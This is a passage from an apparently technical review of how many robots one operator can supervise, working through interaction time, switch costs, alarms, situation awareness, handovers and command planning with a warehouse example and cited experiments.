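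Separate windows cause a similar problem. Wang and Zhu, in Wang's collection, describe an interface with the map below and to the right of the video. Drivers couldn't watch the map update while they concentrated on the video, and they found the map less useful than expected. Wang and Zhu propose putting the video, the map and a model of the robot into one three-dimensional scene, so that the operator doesn't have to look back and forth and combine the information.

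The quality of such a scene depends on its data. Ramos and colleagues consider three-dimensional reconstructions too poor for small parts in a changing environment. Participants in their experiment looked at the virtual model much less than at the camera images, and some lost track of the tool and hit things, which the model was meant to prevent.

No one layout was consistently better in the older experiments either. In one that Prewett and colleagues review, a split screen with two visually consistent views worked better than a single two- or three-dimensional view. In another, users disliked a camera picture set inside a virtual scene. In a third, users decided faster with simple displays than with complex ones but made more errors, and integrating the information reduced the extra time that complex displays took.

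Those results show how time saved in one step can be lost in another. Putting everything on one screen removes the window changes, but the operator may take longer to find the item that matters. A simpler display that leaves items out speeds up the decision, but the operator has to return to the robot later if the decision is wrong. If timing stops when the operator enters the command, that return isn't measured and the simpler display would look like a success.

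### Entering the command

An operator who steers a robot with a joystick is busy for as long as it moves, while one who sets waypoints is finished once the route is entered. But to follow waypoints, the robot needs a precise estimate of its position, which was a problem in the condemned building that Crandall and colleagues describe.

Fewer waypoints save more time, though not always as much as you would expect from the step times. Pointing to a spot and clicking takes 1.2 seconds, so four waypoints take about the five seconds in the warehouse example. If the robot can plan its own route, the operator only has to click on the destination, which saves 3.6 seconds. But a careful operator will look at the proposed route before accepting it. If understanding the display takes two seconds, the saving falls to 1.6 seconds, and it disappears if the route is odd enough that the operator has to check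 it again. Commands can also be so compact that working out what to enter takes longer than entering a less compact one.

Drury and colleagues modelled a change that relieves the operator of even more of the steering. When a robot is stuck among obstacles, the operator of Interface A can free it by joystick. The operator checks the proximity display, turns the camera, chooses a direction, drives a little and then checks the video, map and sonar. One round takes about 15 seconds if the robot moves a foot, and freeing the robot often takes several rounds. In "escape mode", the operator taps one button, the robot finds its own way out, and the operator checks the same three displays at the end.

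With the same step times, escape mode takes the operator about 7 seconds, 1.1 for the button and 6 for the displays. Most of the 8 seconds saved are cognitive time, because the operator no longer has to work out which way to drive. An operator who stays to watch also spends the time the robot takes to free itself. If that is more than 8 seconds, a single successful round by joystick would have been quicker. Escape mode therefore helps most if the operator trusts it enough to turn to another robot.

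When an operator does have to steer, the controls should match the directions on the screen. If a camera faces the robot, a command to move to the robot's left moves it right on the screen, and the operator has to mentally rotate every movement. That rotation counts as cognitive time, even though the equipment causes it. DeJong, Colgate and Peshkin, in Wang's collection, cite a 1971 experiment by Shepard and Metzler in which the time people took to mentally rotate an object rose in proportion to the angle.

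The cheapest remedy is to have software rotate the joystick's directions to match the camera's view. DeJong and colleagues warn that if the camera turns while the operator is holding the stick, the robot may move in a direction the operator didn't intend. With several cameras, they prefer to set up the screens at the same angles to each other as the cameras, so that one joystick setting fits every view. This can put a screen above or behind the operator. The alternative is to change the joystick setting whenever the operator turns to another screen. Using a button for this adds a step, and an eye tracker may change the setting when the operator is only glancing at another screen.

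They built such a workstation, with two screens, for a robot arm thirty miles away. They report a significant improvement in performance but give no task times in the chapter.

Ramos and colleagues tested the match between controls and camera with a second group of 13 people. In one condition, the directions of the hand control stayed fixed whichever camera people looked at. In the other, people clicked on a camera view, a green border marked it as active, and the controls followed that view. The cuts were about one point better on a ten-point scale with matched controls. People also tended to click less, but the difference was not significant. Ramos and colleagues report no time saving.

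The improvement in quality is plausible but uncertain, because the experiment tested many measures without correcting for the number of tests. If the improvement is real, matched controls could still save a supervisor time, since better commands mean fewer return visits. This experiment couldn't show that saving because a cut in styrofoam can't be redone.

### Link delay and confirmation

A slow link can delay each picture or reduce the number of pictures per second. Prewett and colleagues reviewed 14 experiments on frame rate and eight on delay. Overall, people worked faster and made fewer errors with higher frame rates and shorter delays, but the individual results vary:

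- People moving a mechanical arm to a target by camera were faster at higher frame rates, in a comparison of 3, 5 and 30 frames per second.
- In a targeting task with unmanned aircraft, seven update rates from 0.5 to 24 per second made no difference to efficiency, though people gave better ratings to the higher rates.
- In navigation through a building with a camera, four rates from 1.5 to 22 frames per second made no significant difference.
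- In a simulator for ground vehicles, longer delays made people slower and less accurate, and a variable delay was worse than a fixed one.

A high frame rate seems to matter most when the operator's hand has to follow the picture closely, which a supervisor seldom needs to do. The review mostly gives the direction of an effect and not its size, so a designer can't use it to predict how many seconds a change would save.

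If a delay is unavoidable, Prewett and colleagues recommend keeping it constant and training people to work with it. The evidence for keeping it constant is mixed, as one experiment in their review found more errors with a constant delay than with a random one. Evening out a variable delay also makes the average delay longer, because software can only do it by holding back the pictures that arrive early.

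Waypoints also reduce system time. Suppose the round-trip delay between the operator and the robot is two seconds, and a route needs 12 corrections. An operator who steers the robot and waits to see the result of each correction spends 24 seconds waiting, while one who sends the whole route at once waits at most two seconds.

For movements that an operator can't plan in advance, a predictive display can hide some of the delay. The software calculates how the robot will respond to a command and immediately draws the robot's outline in the expected position, on top of the delayed picture. The operator steers the outline and the real robot follows. If the wheels slip or someone walks into the aisle, the prediction can be wrong and the robot can end up away from its outline. The operator therefore has to keep comparing the two, which takes up some of the time previously spent waiting.

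The last delay in the warehouse example is the two seconds until the robot confirms its route. The operator can skip this wait if the interface allows an immediate move to the next robot and raises an alert when a robot rejects a command. When a command fails, however, the operator has to notice the robot, reload its video and understand its situation again, which takes 4 + 3 + 8 = 15 seconds. Leaving early therefore saves time on average if fewer than 2 in 15 commands (about 13 percent) fail. The real limit is somewhat lower, since the robot may stand idle until the operator returns.

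### Testing whether a saving is real

Suppose a new warehouse interface merges two windows and needs fewer waypoints, and the event log shows that system time has fallen from 10 seconds to 6. To check whether operators save those four seconds, the designers should time whole interactions with the old and new interfaces, using similar incidents and people who have practised with both. If interaction time falls from 28 seconds to 24, operators save all four. If it falls only to 27, cognitive time has risen by three seconds, either because the new display takes longer to read or because people used to think while they waited.

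The designers should also measure how long the robots then work alone. If neglect time stays at 140 seconds, attention demand falls from one sixth to 24 / (24 + 140), or just under 15 percent. But if operators now give hastier commands and neglect time drops to 120 seconds, attention demand is 24 / (24 + 120), still one sixth, because the shorter visits come more often. The saving is real if attention demand falls and the robots perform at least as well as before.

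## Switching between robots and regaining situation awareness

The operator in the warehouse example spends 12 of the 18 seconds of cognitive time finding the robot that needs help and understanding its situation. An operator with only one robot would not have to find it and would probably have watched the problem develop. Much of the 12 seconds is therefore switch cost, the extra time or error that comes from moving attention from one robot or task to another. Switch cost depends on how the interface presents the robots, and faster equipment hardly reduces it.

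### Choosing the next robot

An interface can choose which robot the operator sees next by showing the robots in a fixed rotation. This saves the operator the effort of choosing, but a robot in trouble may not be seen until its turn comes. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to a security system that shows a guard the pictures from a building's cameras one after another. Suppose there are 12 cameras and the guard sees each one for five seconds a minute. An intruder who passes in front of one camera for 20 seconds has a 35 in 60 chance of never appearing on the guard's screen.

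Operators can attend to the robots in rotation if they all need help at the same regular intervals, as the six warehouse robots do. Rotation is less suitable for robots that get stuck at unpredictable moments, because their requests for help interrupt the operator.

The operator will usually choose better from a display of all the robots, but this takes effort. Olsen and Goodrich estimate that the search for a robot to help grows in proportion to fan-out (FO) or to its logarithm, and that finding the best one could take effort proportional to FO × log(FO). If choosing takes four seconds with four robots, the three estimates give these times for larger teams:

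| Robots | Grows with log(FO) | Grows with FO | Grows with FO × log(FO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| 8 | 6 s | 8 s | 12 s |
| 16 | 8 s | 16 s | 32 s |

Olsen and Goodrich mention preliminary experiments in which effort rose with fan-out (FO), but they give no times for choosing a robot. Their estimates look like the standard results for how computers search and sort lists. Checking every robot in turn takes time proportional to FO. The time would be proportional to log(FO) only if the display were ordered so well that the operator could rule out half of the remaining robots with each glance. Ranking the whole team takes time proportional to FO × log(FO), but this estimate seems too pessimistic because an operator who can remember the most urgent robot so far needs only one pass.

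Software can also estimate how badly each robot needs attention and send the operator to the one that needs it most. This again reduces the effort of choosing to almost nothing, but the estimate has to be good. Olsen and Goodrich imagine software that looks for lack of progress, and a robot with a bad wheel. Abandoning that robot may be best, but the software keeps sending the operator back to it because it never makes progress. Similarly, a guard whose system favours cameras that detect movement will see a lot of waving trees in a wind storm. Olsen and Goodrich think a bad estimate may be worse than fixed rotation, which at least reaches every robot.

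A simple alert helps operators notice that a robot has stopped. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) had 16 people guide a simulated robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. They either steered the robot directly or gave it waypoints, and with waypoints it sometimes got stuck. Without an alert, people took significantly longer to notice and deal with a stopped robot when they used waypoints than when they steered. A beep and a flashing icon removed the difference. The robot stood still for about three seconds at most on average, but these people had a single robot and could see the entire maze. Goodrich and colleagues caution that false alarms can make warnings much less effective.

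### One alarm at a time or all of them

If robots can report their own problems, the interface can list every alarm and let the operator choose, or show one alarm at a time and so set the order of repairs. *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues, 2014) compared the two designs in a simulated search for victims in an office-like building. The robots followed preset paths while the operator watched small pictures from all their cameras and marked victims on a map. When a robot failed, the operator steered it to its next waypoint.

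In the first experiment, 30 people supervised six robots under three conditions: without alarms, with a panel that showed the status of every robot, and with a queue that showed only the oldest alarm. All the repairs were equally difficult, so their order should not have mattered. But people marked victims sooner with the full panel than with the queue or without alarms. The full panel also helped them detect failures faster than they did without alarms, while the queue did not clearly do so.

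The second experiment used eight robots and four kinds of failure, which took different times to repair. A robot could lose its camera picture, lose its place on the map, respond late to the controls, or get stuck. This time, one of the queues always showed the quickest repair first, the order that provably completes the most jobs.

| | All alarms shown | Quickest repair first | Oldest alarm first |
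|---|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired | more | more | fewer |
| Victims missed | most | fewer | fewest |
| False victims marked | fewer | fewer | more |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | shortest | longer | longer |
| Frustration | highest | lower | lower |

Lewis and colleagues found no difference in the area searched or the number of victims found in either experiment, so the display changed how people worked more than what they achieved. People who saw all the alarms repaired about as many robots as people with the theoretically best queue. They missed more victims, perhaps because monitoring the alarms and choosing between them took attention away from the cameras. Their faster marking is less certain than the table suggests, because Lewis and colleagues list the difference from the quickest-first queue as significant in their summary of results but say in their discussion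 that it only approached significance.

*Task switching and single vs multiple alarms*, another account of these experiments, proposes that people may switch less efficiently when someone else decides that they should. Lewis and colleagues also considered whether the queues sent people to more distant robots, whose surroundings would be less familiar. They measured the distance between each robot that a person selected and the one before. In the first experiment, the average was about the same with the queue (22.7) as with the full panel (23.1), and the second experiment found no difference between its three conditions. So distance does not seem to explain the result, although the paper's abstract suggests that it might. Loss of choice is still a plausible explanation, but neither experiment tested it separately.

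With the queues, the operator could press a button marked "Dead" to stop a robot beyond repair from reporting, since it would otherwise have blocked every alarm behind it. Such a button would also solve the bad-wheel problem. A list sorted by repair time, with this button and a free choice of robot, might combine the strengths of the two designs, but neither experiment included such a list.

### How switch costs change the size of the team

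The type of work can matter as much as the number of robots. In a simulated game of capture the flag, people who supervised four or eight semi-autonomous robots were faster when they repeated an action than when they switched to a different one. Switching took longer when the robots were more highly automated, but the added time was no different with eight robots than with four. An operator with four robots and varied work could therefore lose more time to switching than one with eight robots that all need the same action. The estimates of Olsen and Goodrich concern the search for a robot rather than a change of action, so these results don't contradict them.

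Crandall and colleagues test whether a team is feasible by adding up its robots' attention demands. This test is too lenient if switch costs are high, because the interaction times behind those demands may come from sessions in which people did not have to switch as they would in a real team. Suppose the warehouse's 28-second interaction time came from such sessions, and real switching adds seven seconds to every visit. A visit then takes 35 seconds, and fan-out falls from 6 to 1 + 140 / 35 = 5.

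Switching time also depends on the tasks involved, so the order of visits can determine whether a team is feasible. For example, an operator might supervise two ground robots and two drones, each with an interaction time of 28 seconds and a neglect time of 140 seconds, and need an extra 20 seconds whenever switching from one type to the other. If the operator alternates between types, every visit takes 48 seconds. Each robot is then alone for 3 × 48 = 144 seconds, slightly longer than its neglect time. If the operator visits both ground robots and then both drones, only two of the four visits include the extra 20 seconds, and no robot is alone for more than 124 seconds. The simple test gives the same result for both orders because it adds up the robots' demands regardless of the order of visits.

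Olsen and Goodrich believe that acquiring context is probably the largest contributor to an upper limit on fan-out, whatever the robots can do. A rough calculation supports the weaker claim that better robots still help, but each improvement adds fewer robots than the simple formula predicts. In the warehouse with six robots, choosing and understanding together take 12 seconds, or two seconds per robot. If this time grows in proportion to the team and the other 16 seconds stay the same, doubling neglect time from 140 to 280 seconds raises the number of robots from six to nine, whereas a constant interaction time would allow 11. With ten times the original neglect time, the operator could handle 23 robots instead of 51.

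### What the operator has to rebuild

After choosing a robot, the operator must regain situation awareness. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley divides this awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

For the warehouse operator, perception means seeing that the robot is near its last waypoint and that a shelf lies across the next aisle. After 140 seconds of neglect, the operator's memory of the robot's position is out of date, but the map and video can show the current position. Comprehension means realising that the robot can no longer finish its search by the planned route. This requires knowing which aisles the robot still has to search, which a camera picture doesn't show. Projection means foreseeing that the robot will soon reach its waypoint and stop, or that a detour would take it into another robot's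 path. This requires some idea of how the robot behaves and what the other robots are doing.

Perception alone can take several steps. In the experiments of Lewis and colleagues, an operator who saw a victim in one of the small pictures had to select the robot and then find it on the map by the colour of its window border or its number. The operator then had to work out which way the robot and its camera were facing, from the robot's earlier movement or from landmarks. Some operators might drive the robot a little to see which way it moved on the map. Only then could they estimate where the victim was and decide whether they had already marked it.

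How much situation awareness an operator needs depends on the job. A remote driver, who steers a vehicle from a distance, has to keep predicting what will happen in the next few seconds for as long as the vehicle moves. A remote assistant, who only gives an automated vehicle information or advice, needs to understand the situation well enough to make one decision. Most supervisors of several robots do work closer to the remote assistant's.

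An automatic alert can lengthen the time it takes to understand a robot's situation. An operator who follows an alert misses what they would have learned about the robot's problem by scanning the team and, as Olsen and Goodrich point out, may not know why the software chose this robot. In the warehouse, an alert might cut the time for choosing a robot from 4 seconds to 1, but the operator saves no time overall if understanding its situation then takes 11 seconds instead of 8.

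The longer marking times with the queues fit this account, but they are indirect evidence. Lewis and colleagues measured the time from selecting a robot to marking a victim, and operators in every condition chose where to look for victims. The delay therefore suggests that operators had a poorer overall grasp of the team, but it does not show how long they took to understand the robot that an alarm had sent them to.

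In a mixed team, an operator who switches between types of robot also has to recall what the next one can do. A ground robot, for example, can stop and wait while its operator thinks, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't. According to Olsen and Goodrich, the operator has to load facts about the robot into short-term memory and activate the right mental model of how it behaves. They call this a serious problem but do not say how long it takes.

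A team of identical robots avoids that adjustment but may make confusion more likely. *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design* (McFarlane and Latorella, 2002) reviews an experiment by Czerwinski, Chrisman and Rudisill in which people remembered less about an interrupted task the more it resembled the interruption. An operator with six identical robots in six similar aisles could easily remember a blocked aisle but associate it with the wrong robot. Different colours or clear labels cost very little and might help.

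### Coming back when automation fails

Automation also changes what the operator knows when the interaction begins. An operator who steers a robot knows where it is and why, having decided every movement. A robot that plans its own path may have tried and abandoned two routes since the operator last looked. If it then gets stuck, the operator has to reconstruct its decisions. Researchers describe an operator in this position as "out of the loop".

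Recovery is then slower for two reasons. The operator may notice the failure late, as people did with the waypoint robot when it had no alert. The operator may also take longer to act after noticing, as the slower switching with highly automated robots in the capture-the-flag game suggests. A beep prevents late noticing, but an operator who responds to it immediately may still not know what went wrong.

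Alarms may encourage people to look at the robots less. In the first experiment by Lewis and colleagues, robots went without attention for longer when people had the queue than when they had no alarms. Part of this is intended, since operators don't need to keep checking a robot that will report its own problems. But those checks also kept the operator informed, and without them the operator has more to catch up on when an alarm comes. A robot that fails without raising an alarm is a bigger problem, because an operator who relies on alarms has no reason to look at it.

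It is hard to say how many seconds this adds to a recovery, because the capture-the-flag result concerns switching in general, not recovery from failures. In the maze experiment, the measured time included both noticing the stopped robot and getting it moving again, so it does not separate slow noticing from slow understanding. A cleaner test would alert operators in every condition, vary the robots' autonomy beforehand, and then give all the operators the same failure.

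### Helping the operator catch up

Olsen and Goodrich recommend displaying what the operator would otherwise have to remember. The screen could show what is beside and behind the robot, its recent track, the routes it has tried and its last command. This seems sensible, though the students who ran robots through Crandall's mazes apparently caught up well enough from the current display alone. A visible history probably matters more when the operator can't tell from the current display how the robot got into trouble.

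McFarlane and Latorella report an experiment by Gillie and Broadbent in which people could review what they were doing before they dealt with an interruption. This did not necessarily help them resume the task afterwards. Perhaps they forgot what they had reviewed, in which case a history that is still on the screen when they return should work better.

A short summary of what has changed saves the operator from reading the whole history. The full panel in Lewis and colleagues' experiments gave a limited summary of this kind. It showed each robot's state by colour (green for normal, yellow for a problem, white for manual control) and briefly described any problem. People detected failures faster with it than with no panel. Because the panel combined alarms, colours and descriptions, we can't tell how much the descriptions contributed, though it would be easy to test the same panel with and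 without them.

Stating the reason for an alert should help the operator understand why the software chose this robot. It can also prevent an unnecessary interaction. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026) describes a visual alert that made remote operators of an automated vehicle less likely to intervene when the vehicle could have carried on alone. Feedback about the vehicle's state apparently reassured them that doing nothing was acceptable. In the warehouse, an avoided visit would save the full 28 seconds, far more than a clearer explanation could save during a visit. The study provides little evidence on whether operators who do need to act understand the situation sooner.

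The timing of an alert matters as well. McFarlane and Latorella distinguish four ways for a computer to interrupt someone:

- **Immediate:** the interruption comes as soon as possible, whatever the person is doing.
- **Negotiated:** the computer announces it, and the person decides when to deal with it.
- **Mediated:** a piece of software judges when the person is best able to take it.
- **Scheduled:** the computer holds it until a prearranged time.

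Interruptions can cause errors as well as delays. In one of Latorella's experiments, airline pilots flew descents and approaches in a simulator resembling a Boeing 747, and air traffic control sometimes interrupted them during a procedure. Interrupted procedures were about 53 percent more likely to contain errors. Pilots also failed to tune the radio to the tower's frequency about 14 percent more often. A robot operator who forgets the last waypoint after an interruption may not notice the mistake until the robot is in the wrong aisle.

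McFarlane and Latorella also review work by Speier and colleagues in which interruptions improved performance on simple tasks, perhaps because people had let their minds wander, but worsened it on demanding ones. An alert is therefore least likely to do harm when the operator is only monitoring. But a warehouse operator with six robots receives a request every 28 seconds and is always still handling the previous one, so every alert interrupts a visit to another robot.

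Suppose a second robot calls for help when the warehouse operator has just understood the first robot's situation, 15 seconds into the visit. Finishing the visit takes another 13 seconds. If the operator leaves immediately, the second robot gets help 13 seconds sooner, but on returning to the first, the operator has to load the video (3 seconds) and understand the situation (8 seconds) again. Those extra 11 seconds delay every robot in the team. The operator should therefore finish first unless the second robot is in danger. A negotiated interruption allows this, but the interface must also show quickly how urgent the call is, or the operator will have to leave the first robot to find out.

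### Getting into the loop from a distance

The time needed to regain awareness is now studied in its own right in remote driving, where a vehicle may need help from someone who was not watching it. Mutzenich's (2022) doctoral thesis examines how long remote operators need, and expects them always to have poorer situation awareness than a person in the vehicle. Reisinger's (2025) master's thesis, *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, examines takeovers triggered by an event on the road.

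A single number for the time it takes to regain situation awareness is of little use without a definition of when awareness has returned. It could be when a driver reports being ready, answers a question about the traffic correctly, or steers as well as someone who was driving all along, and these moments can be many seconds apart. For a supervisor of several robots, giving the right command is usually a sufficient test, but a remote driver also has to be ready for what happens immediately afterwards.

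The operator's view on arrival also matters. In a laboratory experiment, 37 people remotely assisted an automated vehicle at a busy city intersection with three camera perspectives, and the perspective affected how long they took to decide. Overlaying data from other sensors on the video helped make up for poor visibility in fog. Both results are for people with only one vehicle to think about. Someone who has just left another vehicle would still have that vehicle's situation in mind and could be slower.

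### Handing over to another crew

Military drone crews regularly face an extreme form of this problem when a new shift takes over an aircraft in flight. *Streamlining the Change-Over Protocol for the RPA Mission Intelligence Coordinator* (Machuca, 2012) cites analyses in which change-over took up to 10 percent of a pilot's mission time with a single aircraft. Taking over four aircraft one after another could take 40 percent if each change-over lasted as long.

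Machuca studied the mission intelligence coordinator, the crew member who filters information and passes it between the crew and people outside it. He used a cognitive task analysis, a step-by-step study of what someone needs to know to do a job, to list every item of information an incoming coordinator must have before taking over. He then redesigned the change-over so that reports and displays would provide these items. Experts estimated how long each item would take under the old and new procedures, and a computer simulation combined the estimates many times to allow for variation. The new procedure could take as little as a third of the time of the old one.

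This result is encouraging, but the test was weak. The durations for the new procedure were estimates, since no crew had used it, and Machuca did not check whether coordinators would know as much afterwards. A faster handover would not be worthwhile if it left out a friendly unit's position. The procedure would also save time for the coordinator, not for the pilot, whose 10 percent made the problem look so serious.

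The method could still help an operator who returns to a neglected robot. A designer could list what the operator must know before giving the next command, such as the robot's position, its unfinished task, the fault and any fixes it has tried, and put only these items at the top of the display. Unlike a fixed summary, an outgoing crew member can also answer questions and mention something that isn't on the list. The operator will still need access to the full history for unusual failures.

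## Planning and communicating the command

After the warehouse operator understands that a fallen shelf is blocking the aisle, 13 seconds of the visit remain. The operator spends six seconds planning the detour and five entering it, and the link takes the other two. Faster equipment can shorten only the seven seconds of entry and link time.

### What the operator has to decide

The operator has to decide what the robot should do, and judge whether it can do it and whether it will need supervision. The robot could go around through the next aisle or leave the blocked part for later. If it goes around, the operator has to judge whether it will fit through the gap at the far end and what it will do if there are boxes on the floor. A robot that might get stuck there needs a different route, so the operator has to consider the robot's abilities when choosing the route.

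Olsen and Goodrich expect planning time to depend little on the size of the team, because five other robots searching elsewhere don't make this planning harder. Their expectation is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and it assumes that the robots have independent tasks. If robots share aisles, a detour for one can block another, and the operator has to plan for both.

A more capable robot takes over some of the planning but can make the rest harder. An operator can easily predict the path of a robot that drives straight ahead until it meets an obstacle. If the robot picks its own route, the operator has to foresee that it might go through an aisle where people are working. Olsen and Goodrich write that instructions become more complicated as robots become more sophisticated, and that an accurate mental model of the robot may be too much to learn. When users don't understand one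 of a robot's abilities, they ignore it and do the planning themselves.

### Trust and the length of a command

An operator who doubts the robot will give it less to do at a time, as the students in the maze experiments did when they set short, safe goals. Suppose the warehouse operator sends the robot through one aisle instead of two. Neglect time falls from 140 seconds to 70, but interaction time hardly changes, because the operator still has to find the robot, understand its situation and choose a route. If entering fewer waypoints saves two seconds, interaction time falls from 28 seconds to 26, and fan-out falls from 6 to 1 + 70 / 26, or about 3.7.

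Caution can still be right, because it avoids failures. The cautious operator spends 52 seconds of attention on 140 seconds of work, 24 more than the 28 seconds spent by the operator who gives one long command. If a failed long command takes 60 seconds to put right and short commands never fail, long commands save attention as long as fewer than 40 percent of them fail. The limit is much lower if a failure could damage the robot or hurt someone.

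Operators may not leave a robot alone more as it improves. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) compares how people corrected a more and a less competent robot. With the more competent robot, people missed fewer needed corrections (2.8 percent against 11.3) but made more unnecessary ones (9.8 percent against 2.0). Each unnecessary correction takes up interaction time and interrupts work that would have gone well. The effect may be smaller when an operator supervises several robots, because the operator has less opportunity to interfere.

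More explanation of a machine's decisions, though an obvious remedy, does not always lead people to trust the machine as much as is warranted, according to a *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships.

### The cost of checking a suggested plan

The interface could suggest a route around the shelf. Without a suggestion, the operator takes 11 seconds to plan a route and enter it. If checking a suggestion takes four seconds and accepting it takes one, a good suggestion reduces the total to five seconds. A bad one increases it to 15, because the operator still has to plan and enter a route after checking the suggestion. Suggestions therefore save time on average if more than 40 percent of them are good. If checking takes nine seconds because the route is hard to follow, more than 90 percent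 have to be good.

This assumes that the operator catches every bad route and then plans as quickly as they would without the aid. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a wrong plan can distract the operator, who might try to repair the suggested route when a completely different one would be better. If the operator misses the error, the robot will need another 28-second visit.

Operators also have a reason to stop checking, because with these figures they save time by accepting every route unseen if fewer than about 22 percent of the routes are bad. This calculation leaves out the robot's lost work and any damage, so the designer has to decide which routes are risky enough to require a check.

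### Guiding an automated planner

Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, tested how much control people should have over a software planner's priorities. Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The planner divided the work among the vehicles. Whenever it found a plan that it scored at least 5 percent better than the current one, a button flashed. The operator could open a screen to compare the plans, try adding tasks, and accept or reject the result.

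One group of ten participants used a planner with fixed priorities. The second group could select one of five priorities at a time, such as covering more area or saving fuel, and the third could select any combination. Everyone completed two 20-minute missions. The groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance or in average time spent on the planning screen.

People who could select only one priority changed it an average of 28.3 times per mission, while those who could combine priorities made 12.4 changes. In the mission with changing orders, the one-priority group found the most targets in the first five minutes, when the main order was to search. But three of its members later destroyed targets when their orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues suspect that the extra interaction led to errors, though three people are too few to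 rule out inexperience or poor training as the cause.

The people who could combine priorities answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other groups and rated their own performance and confidence higher. So they understood the mission better without taking measurably longer to plan, but they did not plan any faster.

Checking a plan can take a long time even when the plan is good, because an operator who can't see why it is good has to look for a mistake that may not exist. One participant complained of having "to trick it into doing things", and another could not see why vehicles stood idle while tasks remained unassigned. Clare and colleagues found that people lost trust in the planner when its final plans looked illogical, whatever their actual quality.

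The operator may also consider factors that the planner does not include. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and others in which six people prepared missions with an algorithm's help. Their instructions said to judge plans by mission time and target value. The best plans by those criteria came from an interface that did not let participants change the algorithm's priorities, but the participants said afterwards that they had also considered risk. A low score for an operator's change is therefore weak evidence of a mistake unless the score includes everything that matters to the operator.

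Other aids suggest what to do next instead of presenting a whole plan. People who used the agent in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) followed most of its advice. On average, they believed they could manage 7.54 drones with it and 6.83 without it. These figures are self-estimates rather than measured capacity, and the difference between them is significant only in a one-sided test. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes an assistant called Copilot, which another team in the underground competition used. A single supervisor sent out six robots in under a minute each. The team had also redesigned the interface to resemble a strategy game, and its supervisor switched between applications less often, so part of any saving was probably system time.

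### Correcting the robot's picture of the world

A robot often chooses a bad route because its information is wrong. The operator can replace the route or correct the information. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of a robot that does not recognise a hazard in a damaged nuclear power plant. The operator could steer it past the hazard by hand each time, mark the hazard on the robot's map, or teach the robot to recognise hazards of that kind.

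Marking a hazard on the map takes a little time once, and the robot can then find its own way around it. Teaching the robot takes longer but could also help with hazards elsewhere. If marking a hazard takes 10 seconds and teaching the robot takes 300, teaching saves time only if the operator would otherwise have to mark more than 30 such hazards.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested these possibilities with 20 people and a simulated robot that cleared land mines. The robot planned its path perfectly from the information it had, but it mislabelled 20 to 30 percent of objects as mines or stones and detected only 10 to 15 percent of the danger zones. Each person used one of five versions of the interface over three simulated days:

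- **Version 0** showed neither the robot's planned path nor its labels.
- **Version 1** showed both but allowed no corrections.
- **Version 2** also let people correct labels and report danger zones.
- **Version 3** added a display of the danger zones the robot had registered, and people could delete false ones.
- **Version 4** also let people adjust the rule that the robot used to tell mines from stones.

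People finished significantly faster with versions 3 and 4 than with versions 0 and 1. They could tell a mine from a stone themselves with every version, but how well they knew the robot's own labels and danger zones depended on the version. With version 4, they typically adjusted the rule on the first day, and the robot then labelled everything correctly for the rest of the mission.

The experiment averaged four people per version, so it can't show which feature helped most. It also measured how long the mission took, not how long people spent interacting. Harutyunyan and colleagues propose measuring the efficiency of the interaction itself by "expression", the change in the robot's information per second of interaction. If the robot has labelled ten objects and the operator corrects two labels in eight seconds, expression is 0.2 / 8, or 0.025 per second. Average expression was highest for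 version 4. The formula counts wrong changes as well as right ones, so a designer should also check whether the robot's information has become more accurate.

### The gulf of execution

Don Norman, who wrote *The Design of Everyday Things*, uses the term "gulf of execution" for the gap between an intention and the inputs that carry it out. Olsen and Goodrich believe many robot interfaces make this gap wider than necessary by accepting only control values, such as a speed or a steering angle. To get the robot around the shelf, the operator has to convert the intended path into a series of turns and distances.

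The operator can instead state the outcome, such as "search aisle 7 from the far end", and let software calculate the turns. This makes the command easier to work out, but the operator no longer knows exactly which path the robot will take.

*HORUS* (2025) compares the two kinds of command in a mixed-reality interface for teams of mobile robots. People who gave the robots goals finished about 23 percent faster than people who steered them. They tended to send robots to different areas, while those who steered often worked with one robot at a time. Overall workload was almost the same, at 2.43 and 2.48 on a five-point scale. Mental demand was higher with goals (3.1 against 2.5) and frustration was lower (1.6 against 2.5). The difference in mental demand may be chance, because the ratings varied widely between people, but it is consistent with people spending less effort on steering and more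 on planning.

An operator who speaks to a robot still has to turn a goal into control values if the robot needs them. In *Tactile-Based Human Intent Recognition for Robot Assistive Navigation* (2025), four of the five people who steered a robot by voice found the speech recognition imperfect and said that frequent commands could be tedious, especially for large turns. Naming a destination would have replaced most of those commands.

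An interface can also require more precision than the operator has. *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication* (2025) had 28 people tell a robot how unsure they were about parts of a task. They gave a ranking interface a usability score of 76.4, against 66.6 for one that took more precise input. A warehouse operator who only suspects that a missing pallet is in aisle 7 might find it easier to rank the aisles than to give each a probability.

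### A robot that takes orders in logic

Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that receives its orders and a description of the world in predicate logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. An order might be that, for every shelf in aisle 7, the robot has photographed that shelf. Because the order specifies an outcome rather than a control value, the robot can work out the movements itself. But the operator has to translate the intention into logic and include conditions that a person would take for granted, such as not driving under a raised forklift to photograph a shelf.

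Suppose such a robot can work alone in the warehouse for 1,400 seconds, ten times as long as before. Its attention demand stays at one sixth if an interaction takes 280 seconds, so the operator gains if the orders take less time. If writing and checking them takes 600 seconds (ten minutes), attention demand rises to 600 / 2,000, or 30 percent, and fan-out falls from 6 to 3.3.

Olsen and Goodrich apply the same reasoning to the engineers who program an autonomous robot. If the engineers have to reprogram the robot whenever its performance needs to improve, their work is also a form of interaction, and it may take much more time than the robot spends running alone. A measurement that starts when the operator sits down does not include this work.

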